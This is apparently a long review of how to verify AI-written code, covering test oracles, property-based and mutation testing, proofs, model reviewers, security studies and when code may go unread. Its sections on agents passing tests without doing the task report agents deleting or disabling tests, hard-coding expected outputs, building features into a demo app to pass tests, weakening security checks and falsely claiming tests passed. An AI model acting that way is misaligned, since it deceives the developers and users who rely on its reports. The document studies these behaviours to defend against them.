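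A staged release limits the damage from faults that testing missed. The pipeline could first process live reports without acting on them, then suggest records for developers to accept, then assign reports automatically for one component. Jarmak recommends extending an agent's authority separately for each type of action, because success at classifying reports is no evidence that the agent can safely merge patches. Pan and colleagues advise limiting early use to tasks that a person confirms, and restricting irreversible actions until the controls have worked in practice.

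After release, the team can use an error budget to decide when to intervene. If it expects 800 reports over four weeks and accepts a wrong component in 5% of them, its budget is 40 errors. If developers have corrected 30 records after two weeks, the team should stop changing the pipeline, send new records to people and look for the cause. Serious failures need a separate rule that stops the pipeline after a single unauthorised deletion.

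Pan and colleagues adapt failure mode and effects analysis, an older engineering method, to decide what to monitor. Engineers list the ways a system can fail, along with the causes, warning signs and controls for each. The adapted version has four levels: technical components, the agent's working loop, the agent's conduct, and how several agents and people work together. The table applies this version to the bug pipeline.

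| Level | Possible failure | Warning sign | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | Reports from a new phone app confuse the classifier | Developers correct more records | Send those reports to a person and label a new sample |
| Working loop | The agent keeps trying the same fix | Unusually long runs | Limits on time and attempts |
| Conduct | The agent deletes a failing test | A change in the test folder | A separate program that blocks the change |
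| Cooperation | A reviewing agent repeats the patch writer's mistake | The two agents almost never disagree | A check that runs the program |

The program that blocks forbidden actions has to be outside the agent's control, so that the agent can't switch it off. Developers should record the cause of each failure in live use and correct it. Pan and colleagues treat a new prompt or a tighter permission as a repair, and compare the failure rates before and after it, adjusting for how much people used the system. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured how much controls of this kind improve reliability in live use.

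### What the controls cost

In Xu's experiment, refusing unauthorised actions did not noticeably slow the system, but the full design, with saved records, identifiers and reconciliation, handled only about one seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. On one of the two test machines, the typical action took 91 milliseconds longer, and the slowest took over a second longer. The slowdown could matter for a service that performs thousands of small actions, but not for a pipeline that opens a few dozen pull requests a week after agent runs lasting many minutes.

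Extra model runs are more expensive. In the spreadsheet team's example, retrying only the patches that fail a check would increase agent runs by about 30%, while having three models write every patch would triple them. Voting on the short bug records would be much cheaper, but the team should first test whether voting does better than its best model alone.

People's time is likely to be the largest cost. A developer who spends two minutes checking each of 200 records a week needs nearly seven hours. Checking only the 20 most doubtful records, for five minutes each, takes less than two hours, but any errors in the other 180 will go through.

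Strict controls can also stop useful work. When Xu made the step that saves evidence for an action fail, the full design left 75 of 100 actions unfinished instead of marking them complete without a record. Stopping is sensible when the action is deleting a user's file, but the team may prefer to continue and repair the record later when the action is adding a label to a bug report.

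## What can show that code written by a model is correct?

Retries and fallbacks help only if the pipeline can detect a bad patch. This requires an oracle, something that decides whether a result is correct, such as a test suite, a reference answer or a proof checker. Good oracles are hard to find, which software engineers call the oracle problem. A test suite shows only that a program gave the expected results on the inputs somebody chose, and the expected results may be wrong.

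An agent's decision to submit its work is very weak evidence that the work is correct. In *Confident and Wrong*, which Jarmak cites, GPT-5 attempted 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks five times each. It submitted a patch in all 250 runs, but only 44% of the patches passed the benchmark's tests. On 19 of the tasks all five patches failed, and the failed patches for a task resembled one another, so the model had probably misread the issue report in the same way each time. Jarmak calls this directional evidence because it comes from one author and a small sample. GPT-5 is also an old model by now, and a few of the failed patches may have been correct, since some SWE-bench tests reject working patches.

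### Tests that repeat the code's mistake

An agent that writes both the code and the tests can build the same wrong assumption into both. Suppose a spreadsheet program crashes when it exports more than 1,000 rows, and the agent treats 1,000 as the intended limit. It stops the crash by dropping every row after the thousandth, then writes a test that expects 1,000 rows from a sheet of 1,001. The test passes, but users lose data when they export larger sheets.

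Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how a model's own faulty code affects the tests it writes. They had five models, most of them small, solve short Python problems, and kept solutions with faults that were hard to expose. Each model then wrote tests for its own faulty solutions. The tests detected 14% of the faults when the model wrote them in the same conversation, after the code, and 25% when it wrote them in a new conversation and saw only the task description. Even deliberately vague descriptions led to better tests than the code did.

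Both kinds of test suite executed at least 95% of the lines of code, so a team that looked only at coverage (the share of lines that the tests execute) would have seen no difference. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) also finds that coverage is a weak indicator of how well tests detect bugs when a model writes the tests from buggy code.

Few model-written tests contain checks that can never fail. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) found such checks in only 0.06% of 261,566 tests written by one open model. A more likely weakness is that the tests expect the wrong results. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), only about 3% of the tests that models wrote from buggy code failed on that code and passed on the corrected version. Some tools make this problem worse by discarding any new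 test that fails on the current code. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) points out that this can remove the tests that expose a bug.

Telling the agent to write a test first is not enough to solve the problem. In *Confident and Wrong*, GPT-5's success rate stayed at 44% when it had to write and run a failing test before editing any code. An agent that has misread the report will probably write the wrong test too.

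A second copy of a model can test code better than the copy that wrote it. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, had Claude Sonnet 5.5 build three small services from written specifications and test its own work. They checked how many of 46 planted faults the tests would catch. The builder's tests caught 85% on average. A second copy of the model, working in a new conversation, wrote tests from the specification before it saw the code and added more afterwards, and these caught 95%. Tests by GPT-5.5, a model from another company, caught 85%, so the new conversation helped and the change of company did not, at least for this pair of models. The builder's programs contained no faults of their own, so the study can't show how often a verifier finds a builder's real bugs, only how well the tests would catch later mistakes.

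### A function that loses bug reports

Suppose an agent writes a function that sorts new reports for the developers by severity, most severe first, and then by age, oldest first. Each report has a number, a severity and the minute it arrived.

```python
RANK = {"critical": 0, "major": 1, "minor": 2, "trivial": 3}

def order_queue(reports):
    slots = {}
    for number, severity, minute in reports:
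        slots[(RANK[severity], minute)] = (number, severity, minute)
    return [slots[key] for key in sorted(slots)]
```

The function stores each report under its severity and arrival time, then reads the reports back in order. If two critical reports arrive in the same minute, the second overwrites the first, so developers never see the first one.

The fastest checks take seconds and examine the code without running it, so they also cover lines that no test executes. A type checker confirms that each value is of the right kind, for example that the code never tries to sort a number. Other static analysis tools look for suspicious patterns, such as a variable that nothing uses. These tools can catch some common errors in generated code. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) describes an older benchmark in which most incorrect programs failed with type errors or by using attributes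 that did not exist. But `order_queue` takes a list of reports and returns a list of reports, so a type checker would report no error even if the order were wrong.

An example test runs the function on chosen inputs:

```python
def test_order():
    a, b, c = (1, "minor", 5), (2, "critical", 9), (3, "major", 7)
    assert order_queue([a, b, c]) == [b, c, a]
```

This test is reasonable, and it passes. It would catch a function that put trivial reports first, but it can't catch the lost report because no two reports in the test have the same severity and the same minute.

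### Property-based testing

A property is a statement that should hold for every valid input. A property-based test has a generator, which produces many random inputs, and an oracle, which checks the property on each result. One property of `order_queue` is that every report that goes in also comes out. With Hypothesis, a Python library for such tests, the team could write:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

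report = st.tuples(st.integers(1, 999),
                   st.sampled_from(list(RANK)),
                   st.integers(0, 9))

@given(st.lists(report, unique_by=lambda r: r[0]))
def test_no_report_is_lost(reports):
    assert sorted(order_queue(reports)) == sorted(reports)
```

Hypothesis tries 100 lists by default. When a list fails the test, it looks for a smaller one that still fails, which here would be something like two critical reports that both arrived in minute 0. The developer doesn't have to think of this case in advance.

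The choice of generator affects how likely the test is to find the bug. The test draws minutes from 0 to 9 so that ties are common. If all values are equally likely, about 71% of lists of ten reports contain a tie. If the minutes were drawn from a whole day, fewer than 1% would, and a test of 100 lists would miss the bug almost half the time.

The choice of property matters too. A test that checked only whether the output was in the right order would pass even with reports missing, because the remaining ones are in order. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, make the same point about a sorting function that drops elements.

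Models can write useful tests of this kind even for large, mature programs. Naziri and colleagues had an agent running Claude Opus 5 test ten of them, including the database PostgreSQL and the compiler GCC. The researchers filed 180 bug reports, of which 44 duplicated other people's recent reports. By the time the study appeared, maintainers had confirmed 65 of the other 136 and rejected three. One bug was in a tool that lists when scheduled jobs will run. For a job set to run every second day of the week, starting on Sunday, the tool wrongly listed a run at midnight on Monday. The agent found the bug by writing a 92-line model of the rules in the manual and comparing the tool's output with it.

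Many failures were false alarms. The researchers examined 30 distinct failures from the agent's tests and judged nine to be real faults (30%, 95% interval 17% to 48%). In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, an earlier study of Python packages, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) judged 56% of their agent's bug reports valid. When a test fails, someone therefore has to check that the program is supposed to have the property being tested. As Jarmak warns, an agent that keeps revising code to satisfy a wrong test moves it further from correct behaviour.

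Example tests are still needed alongside property tests because it is often easier to state the right answer for one case than a rule for all cases. In *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) recommend using both.

### Comparing with a reference implementation

If a trusted program already does the same job, a test can run both programs on random inputs and compare the results. Python's built-in sorting function, set to sort by severity and then by minute, would be a reference for `order_queue`, and any list with a tie would reveal the lost report. This reference is so short that the team should use it in place of `order_queue`. The method is more valuable when an agent rewrites old code to make it faster or moves it to another language, since the old version can supply the expected results, though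 its bugs will make some of them wrong.

A test can reveal an error with only a partial reference for the correct output. In the study by Naziri and colleagues, one test queried PostgreSQL for a single value from a range of rows and for the complete list of values in that range. The first query sometimes returned an empty value even though the list had an entry in that position. About 41% of the agent's tests compared a result with another run or another implementation in this way.

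### Mutation testing

Mutation testing checks how well a test suite detects errors in code. A tool makes small changes to the code, such as replacing "less than" with "greater than", and runs the test suite on each changed copy, called a mutant. A mutant that passes every test points to behaviour that no test checks.

Suppose the tool changes `order_queue` so that it stores reports by severity alone. The mutant loses all but one report of each severity, but `test_order` has only one of each, so the mutant survives. The team could add a test with two major reports that arrive in minutes 5 and 7. This test fails on the mutant but still passes on the original function, whose bug appears only when the minutes are equal.

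The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests detect, excluding those that behave like the original program. In Sion and April's study, the builder's tests had a median score of 95% but never caught two planted faults. One fault tied an operation identifier to a login session instead of to the user, and the other did the same with the user's place in a list of results. The separate verifier caught these faults in six of ten chances. A high mutation score therefore can't rule out gaps where several rules interact, though a low one is good evidence that tests are weak.

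### What a proof settles and what it leaves open

A test samples the possible inputs, while a proof covers all of them. The team would write a specification in a formal language, such as the one used by the proof checker Lean. For `order_queue`, it could state that for every list of reports:

1. The output contains exactly the same reports as the input.
2. No report in the output is less severe than the one after it.
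3. Reports of equal severity appear in order of arrival.

A model or a person then writes a proof that the code satisfies the specification. Nobody has to trust the author of the proof, because the checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. The faulty function has no valid proof, because it violates the first statement when a list contains a tie.

A proof can be several times as long as the code, as it is for the model server Vosti. If a model writes the proof, the main work left for people is to decide whether the specification describes what the team wanted. Without the first statement above, a function that always returned an empty list would satisfy the specification. Even the full specification may be wrong, because it lets a trivial report wait forever if critical and major ones keep arriving, and the team may not want that.

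Sion and April describe a gap between what people need and what the specification requires. Proofs and tests can close only a second gap, between the specification and the program. A third gap lies between the assumed environment and the real one, since even a proof like Vosti's relies on the compiler and the hardware.

The team can test a specification as it would test code, by giving it examples of right and wrong results. For example, the specification should reject an empty output for a list of one report. The team must also prevent the agent from weakening the specification or adding unproved assumptions, because either could make the proof easy and worthless. Sion and April suggest formal verification for critical guarantees where the code is suitable. In the spreadsheet program, one such guarantee might be that a failed export never damages the original file.

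### How agents pass tests without doing the task

An agent that works until its tests pass can stop at a wrong program, because many wrong programs pass. Some are incomplete in ways the tests don't check. Others hard-code the expected outputs for particular test inputs, or pass only because the agent has changed or disabled a test.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests for each feature. Hidden tests then combined the same features, as a real user would. Almost every agent came close to a perfect score on the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. The largest gaps were about 21 percentage points on tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, and reached 100 points on those with more than 25,000. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. Zhao and colleagues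 treat the whole gap as gaming, though it must also include ordinary failures to make the features work together, and the difference hardly matters to a team deciding whether to release the program.

Agents can also pass a test suite whose code they never see. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents to rebuild a table component as a reusable library in another web framework. A suite of 222 tests checked its behaviour through a small demonstration app. In some runs, the agents could use the suite as often as they liked but saw only each test's name and whether it passed.

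Without the suite, the agents produced real but unfinished libraries that passed 148 to 189 tests. In the 11 runs where they used it, they passed 221 or 222. But in seven of those runs, the agent built at least one main feature, such as sorting, directly into the demonstration app, and the library's version was unused or missing. One run had no library at all. GPT-5.5 did this even when its instructions described the tests as a development aid, not the goal.

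Ma and colleagues confirmed the problem by disabling parts of the libraries. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 tests of column resizing still passed with the library's resizing code switched off. The same change made 12 of the 29 tests fail in a Claude run that had used its library properly. Any team can run this check on a component that an agent reports having built.

Several other safeguards follow from these results:

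- **Hidden tests.** The team keeps some tests that the agent can neither read nor run, and includes cases that combine features. For the export fault, a hidden test could export a large sheet that also has merged cells and a filter.
- **Protected test files.** The agent may add tests, but the harness grades the patch with its own copy of the existing ones and reports any attempt to change them.
- **Limited feedback.** When a hidden test fails, Sion and April's verifier tells the builder the input, the observed behaviour and the broken guarantee, but does not show the test or suggest a fix.

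Agents repair fewer of their mistakes when feedback is limited. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten models chains of 20 consecutive requests from real Python projects. Without feedback, the models completed 51% of the chains on average. This rose to 59% when each failed request was followed by the message "verification failed" and one chance to repair it. For two models studied further, naming the failing tests once worked about as well as three rounds of the bare message. The team can give detailed feedback during development if it keeps a final set of tests that the agent never gets feedback on.

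A verifier's tests also need checking before they can block a release automatically. In Sion and April's study, only 0.7% of the tests from the most thorough verifier were wrong. But each program had to pass every test in a suite, and the suites would have blocked 8 of 15 correct programs even after the researchers repaired a fault in their own test software. The builder should be able to dispute a failed test, and a person should settle the dispute.

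### What reviewers catch

A second model can review every patch cheaply, but current models are poor at recognising subtle errors. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models each judge 1,090 wrong and 1,090 correct implementations of the same requests. The models could run the code and write tests. The table shows four of the ten models.

| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected |
|---|---|---|
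| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 93% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94% | 1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 58% |

GPT-6 Astra rejected correct code about as often as wrong code, even though it looks like the most careful reviewer. Suppose the spreadsheet team's agent writes 100 patches, 30 of them bad. At these rates, Astra would reject about 18 of the bad patches and 41 of the good ones. Opus 5.5, the best of the ten models at distinguishing good code from bad, would reject about seven bad patches and five good ones, and accept the other 23 bad ones. The GPT models were also far more lenient towards their own code than towards other models' code.

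An agent had already submitted the wrong implementations in this test as finished, so obvious errors were probably rare. Model reviewers may do better on rougher work. They can also help compare an agent's claims with the log of its run. In Podivilov and colleagues' tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, 7 of 32 model-written reviews flagged unreliable checks or reports, including claims that tests had passed when the log showed failures.

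Cuadron and Gupta did not test human reviewers, so their figures can't show whether people would have caught more. People can add knowledge that is missing from the tests and the specification. A developer who knows the spreadsheet program would know that an export must not drop rows, even if the code passes every test. But the developer has to notice the line that drops them, which is harder when the patch is long and when passing tests have already made the code seem correct.

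Reviewers should therefore focus on where automatic checks are weakest. Jarmak recommends sending each kind of fault to the simplest mechanism that can detect it, so nobody should spend review time on type errors or formatting. Sion and April propose that people approve a short list of guarantees before the agent starts, then read a report of what the checks confirmed, contradicted and left untested. This takes less reading than reviewing the code, but it relies on the list being complete.

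The team can read some patches line by line and sample the rest. Those that most deserve a full reading are:

- **Changes that could do lasting harm**, such as code that saves or deletes users' files, handles passwords or changes permissions.
- **Changes that other work will build on.** In Cuadron and Gupta's chains, a request failed about twice as often when an earlier mistake was still in the code, and agents seldom repaired such mistakes later.
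- **Changes with weak or conflicting evidence**, such as surviving mutants, a disputed test, or edits to the tests themselves.

A corrected spelling in a menu needs far less checking. The team should still read a random sample of the patches it considers low-risk, because a patch that silently drops rows of data can look routine.

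## When is it reasonable to accept AI-written code without reading it?

The spreadsheet team reads its riskiest patches and samples the rest, but some people read none of the code a model writes for them. Whether that is sensible depends mostly on what the code is for.

### From vibe coding to agentic engineering

The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" in a February 2025 post, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog (Willison, 2025). Karpathy told a model what he wanted, mostly by voice, and accepted every change without reading the diffs, which list the lines each change adds and removes. He pasted error messages back without comment, and if the model couldn't fix a bug, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. The code grew beyond his usual understanding. He thought this was "not too bad for throwaway weekend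 projects", but many people who took up the term ignored that limit.

In October 2025, *Vibe engineering* (Willison, 2025) proposed its title as a name for the opposite approach, in which experienced developers use agents but remain accountable for the software. They plan in advance, write automated tests and documentation, review code and test by hand. According to *Agentic Engineering* (Osmani, 2026), Karpathy suggested "agentic engineering" for this approach in February 2026. Willison started using that term later that month. Osmani prefers it because "vibe" sounds casual, which would worry an executive whose payment system was at stake.

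A model may write every line in either approach, but the two differ in whether anyone understands the code, checks it and takes responsibility for the result. Osmani wants developers to do all three, which means reviewing every diff and leaving out any module they can't explain. But a developer can also test code thoroughly and take responsibility for it without ever reading it.

In May 2026, Willison admitted in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like* that he no longer reviews every line his agents write, even for production software. He expects Claude Code to get routine jobs right, such as running a database query and returning the results as JSON. He compares this to using another team's image-resizing service, where he would read the documentation but look at the code only if something went wrong. The comparison makes him uneasy because Claude Code, unlike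 a team, has no reputation to protect and can't answer for its mistakes. He still considers it grossly irresponsible to vibe code software for other people.

By the end of August, Willison was less apologetic about accepting code he hadn't read. He describes the key skill as giving agents clear instructions and then verifying their changes with confidence, and argues that reading every line was never the most effective way to verify them (Willison, 2026).

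### The case for leaving code unread

If someone builds a tool only for their own use, a bug usually harms nobody else. Willison has a collection of 244 vibe-coded tools (Willison, 2026), and reading all their code would probably take him more time than he will ever lose to their bugs. Osmani also accepts vibe coding for prototypes, demonstrations and experiments that people will throw away.

People who can't program can't evaluate a diff, and without AI-written code they would often have no software at all. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model classified each transcript by whether the user had achieved their goal. A "verified success" also required firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved work or the user's confirmation. In sessions that changed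 code, people in software occupations had a verified success 34% of the time and people in other occupations 29%. Knowledge of the subject mattered more. Across all sessions, users who seemed to be novices at the task had a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for those with at least intermediate knowledge.

An accountant can get a working script by knowing exactly which rules it has to follow. But Anthropic could not see what happened to the code after the session, and people who don't work in software may have attempted simpler programs. A session could also count as a verified success even if the program had a serious security hole.

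The best argument for accepting unread code in professional software is that developers could better spend the time writing tests. Reading a patch checks it once, while a property-based test written in the same time will also check every later version. Reading also becomes less productive as models improve, because fewer patches contain faults.

### Security flaws that ordinary use doesn't reveal

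Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, collected 9,041 open-source applications in which AI agents had written at least 90% of the code. About 11% were live on the internet. The researchers picked 200 of the live web applications at random and ran four automated audits on each. An agent then tried to confirm the suspected flaws with harmless probes, and two of the researchers checked those that remained. They found 1,186 flaws and rated two thirds of them critical or high severity. They found at least one flaw in 182 of the 200 applications (91%).

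In one application, the login code contained a note to add password verification later. Nobody did, so anyone who knew a user's email address could log in as that user. In another, the agent protected a new group of functions with an access check but left 11 older ones open. Another 100 flaws arose when an agent weakened a security control to remove a visible error. Such applications can work perfectly for legitimate users, and a test that logs in with the correct password will pass even if the program accepts any password.

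The researchers did not audit human-written applications in the same way, so the study has no comparison group. The 90% threshold is based only on who wrote the code, and some owners may have read theirs. The results show that serious flaws are common in these applications, but not how many of those flaws someone reading the code would have caught.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested AI-written code for 186 features from open-source Python projects, checking function and security separately. In the best of 12 set-ups, which used Claude 4 Sonnet, 57% of the solutions worked but only 11.8% were secure. These figures exaggerate the everyday risk because the researchers chose features whose original human-written versions also had a security flaw. Claude 4 Sonnet is also an old model now.

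Even newer models write insecure code more often when similar code in the project is insecure. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects. Both tasks in a pair required the same code, but similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one and insecure in the other. On average, the share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%. A warning not to copy existing bugs reduced the gap but did not eliminate it.

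The researchers chose places where memory errors had occurred before, so most changes are less risky than these. The effect was also much smaller when the new code didn't depend on the old. In 96 tasks that asked for a separate web application, insecure neighbouring applications lowered the share of correct and secure solutions by 3.4 percentage points compared with having no neighbours. Even so, the results suggest that a flaw in unread code can lead to similar flaws in code written later.

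Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own insecure code, and the agents identified the flaw about 70% of the time. A separate security review by a model is therefore worth running. The researchers asked only about insecure code, so it is unclear how many false alarms such a review would raise.

### Maintenance, responsibility and habit

Maintainers may reject code that passes its tests. METR (2026) comes close to comparing tests with reading. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each patch. Nearly all the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. As a baseline, the maintainers also reviewed human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. Even after METR adjusted for this baseline, about half of the AI-written patches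 that passed the tests were not good enough to merge.

Some of the rejected patches did not fix the problem or broke other code, while others only had poor style. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the agents, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to comments. For those models and projects, maintainers who read the code found many problems that the tests had missed. But they also rejected almost a third of the human patches that had already been merged, which suggests that reviewers' standards vary.

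Unread code may also need more rework. *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (2026) analysed about 110,000 open-source pull requests and found that developers later changed or replaced more of the code written by agents than of the code written by people. The agents' code may be lower in quality, or developers may use agents more in parts of a project that change often.

If a program loses users' data, the people who released it are responsible for the harm, whether or not they read the code. The agent that wrote the code can't take that responsibility for them.

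Willison worries that each time unread code turns out to be right, he becomes more likely to trust the next piece, perhaps at the wrong moment. He calls this the "normalization of deviance". A project's appearance has also become less informative, because he can now produce one with a hundred commits (saved changes), tidy documentation and thorough tests in half an hour, and it looks the same as one made with great care. He gives more weight to whether someone has used the software every day for a couple of weeks.

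Some evidence suggests that people review code less often as automation grows. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 AI-related code repositories from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8 percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor eliminated this gap. Among "fleet operators", a highly automated group of contributors, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

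### What happened when a company reviewed less

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to colleagues in the same months, and linked a roughly 1.5-fold increase to AI use. They could not tell how much of the remaining growth was due to AI.

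Human reviewers could not keep up:

| Share of pull requests | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | 19% | 84% |

But the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository.

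This is useful evidence that a company can cut back human review without an immediate drop in quality, but weaker evidence that reading is unnecessary, because automated review grew at the same time and people still reviewed two thirds of the changes. He and his colleagues did not compare faults in reviewed and unreviewed changes, and the changes that skipped human review may have been the safest. Counting reversions also misses security holes, faults that nobody has noticed yet, and code that will be hard to change later.

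The review *Vibe Coding* cites less favourable figures from Faros AI, covering 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster than individual output. Incidents reflect users' experience more closely than reversions do, but these figures also combine code that people read with code they didn't.

### More code, but how much more software?

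In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who used autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone made 180% more commits, but contributed to only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

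Lines of code rose to about 17.3 times their earlier level and releases to about 1.3 times, so the average release contained about 13 times as many lines. Few teams could read that much more code with the same care, so a team that insists on reading everything will probably have to release less code than its agents can write.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to steps that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and managing releases. The study did not measure the effect of review separately, so it does not show that reading code holds back useful software, as a supporter of vibe coding might conclude. More releases may also bring little benefit. The number of new apps rose across four large marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The researchers could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads, and their data leaves out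 software that companies build for internal use.

METR has tested whether AI saves developers time. In its first trial, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each of 246 tasks that 16 experienced developers completed in early 2025, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. METR (2026) reports a larger trial that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

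| Developers | Effect of AI on time per task | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of the same developers, later | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers the newer figures unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others declined to take part. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the typical respondent estimated that AI made them three times as fast and raised the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew that people had overestimated such gains before, reported the smallest increase in value.

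Developers' experience and the type of work also matter. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes a small industrial trial in which using an agent did not improve speed, the number of tasks completed or functionality, partly because the developers were new to agents.

These studies measure speed or output, and none randomly assigned code to be read or left unread. A team that wants to know what it loses by not reading AI-written code has to look at its own patches.

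### Matching the checks to the stakes

Reading a patch is worth the time if

chance of catching a fault that other checks missed × cost of that fault > cost of reading.

Suppose a patch takes 15 minutes to read, and reading reveals a fault in one patch out of 100. The team then reads for 25 hours to find each fault. That time is well worth spending to catch an export that empties users' files, but far too long for a chart in the wrong colour.

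How serious a fault is depends on how much harm it does, whether anyone can undo the harm, and how long the code stays in use. Faults have more time to appear in code that stays in use longer. Developers will also have to change that code later, so understanding it is useful even if it has no faults. The table applies these three criteria to code the spreadsheet team might want.

| Code | If it fails | Can the team undo the harm? | Lifetime | Reasonable checks |
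|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script that counts this week's bug reports | A developer sees a wrong total | Yes, by running it again | A day | Run it and see whether the total is plausible |
| Prototype of a new chart menu, with invented data | A demonstration goes badly | Yes | Weeks | Try it out, then discard the code |
| Change to chart colours in the product | Some charts are hard to read | Yes, in the next update | Years | Automated tests and review by a model; read a random sample |
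| Internal page that displays users' bug reports | Private details leak | No | Years | Tests of who can see what; read the code that controls access |
| Fix for the export fault | Users lose data | Often not | Years | Hidden tests with large files; read every line |
| Change to login or sync | Strangers open users' files | No | Years | Security tests, plus a full reading by someone who knows security |

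The most serious answer in each row should determine how carefully the team checks the code. A script that the team will run only once still needs a careful reading if it deletes old reports from the live database. The size of a change is a poor guide, since one line can switch off a password check.

Code can also move from one row to another, as when a prototype goes into real use. Deng and colleagues traced 174 of the flaws they found to designs meant for a demonstration. One application stored users' login tokens in the browser with an encoding that anyone can reverse, and a comment in the code described this as a quick demo. The team should decide in advance when to stop treating code as a prototype, for example when it first handles real data, someone outside the team uses it, or another program depends on it. At that point, a developer should read the code or rebuild it properly.

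Limiting the harm unread code can do is often easier than reading more of it. A team can give a prototype invented data and no access to live systems, or release a change to a few users first. Someone who can't program can keep a tool to themselves, leave logins and payments to an established service, and ask a programmer to review the code before strangers use it.

He et al. recommend that organisations decide beforehand which changes may skip human review, and keep track of the code that nobody reads any more. The spreadsheet team could test such a rule by reading 60 randomly chosen patches that would qualify. If none has a fault worth fixing, the true rate of such faults is probably below 5%, which would be acceptable for chart colours but not for code that saves files.

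The team should repeat the test when it changes the model or the harness. A named developer should be responsible for the rule. If a sampled patch has a serious fault, that developer should require people to go back to reading that kind of change until the team has a test that would have caught the fault.
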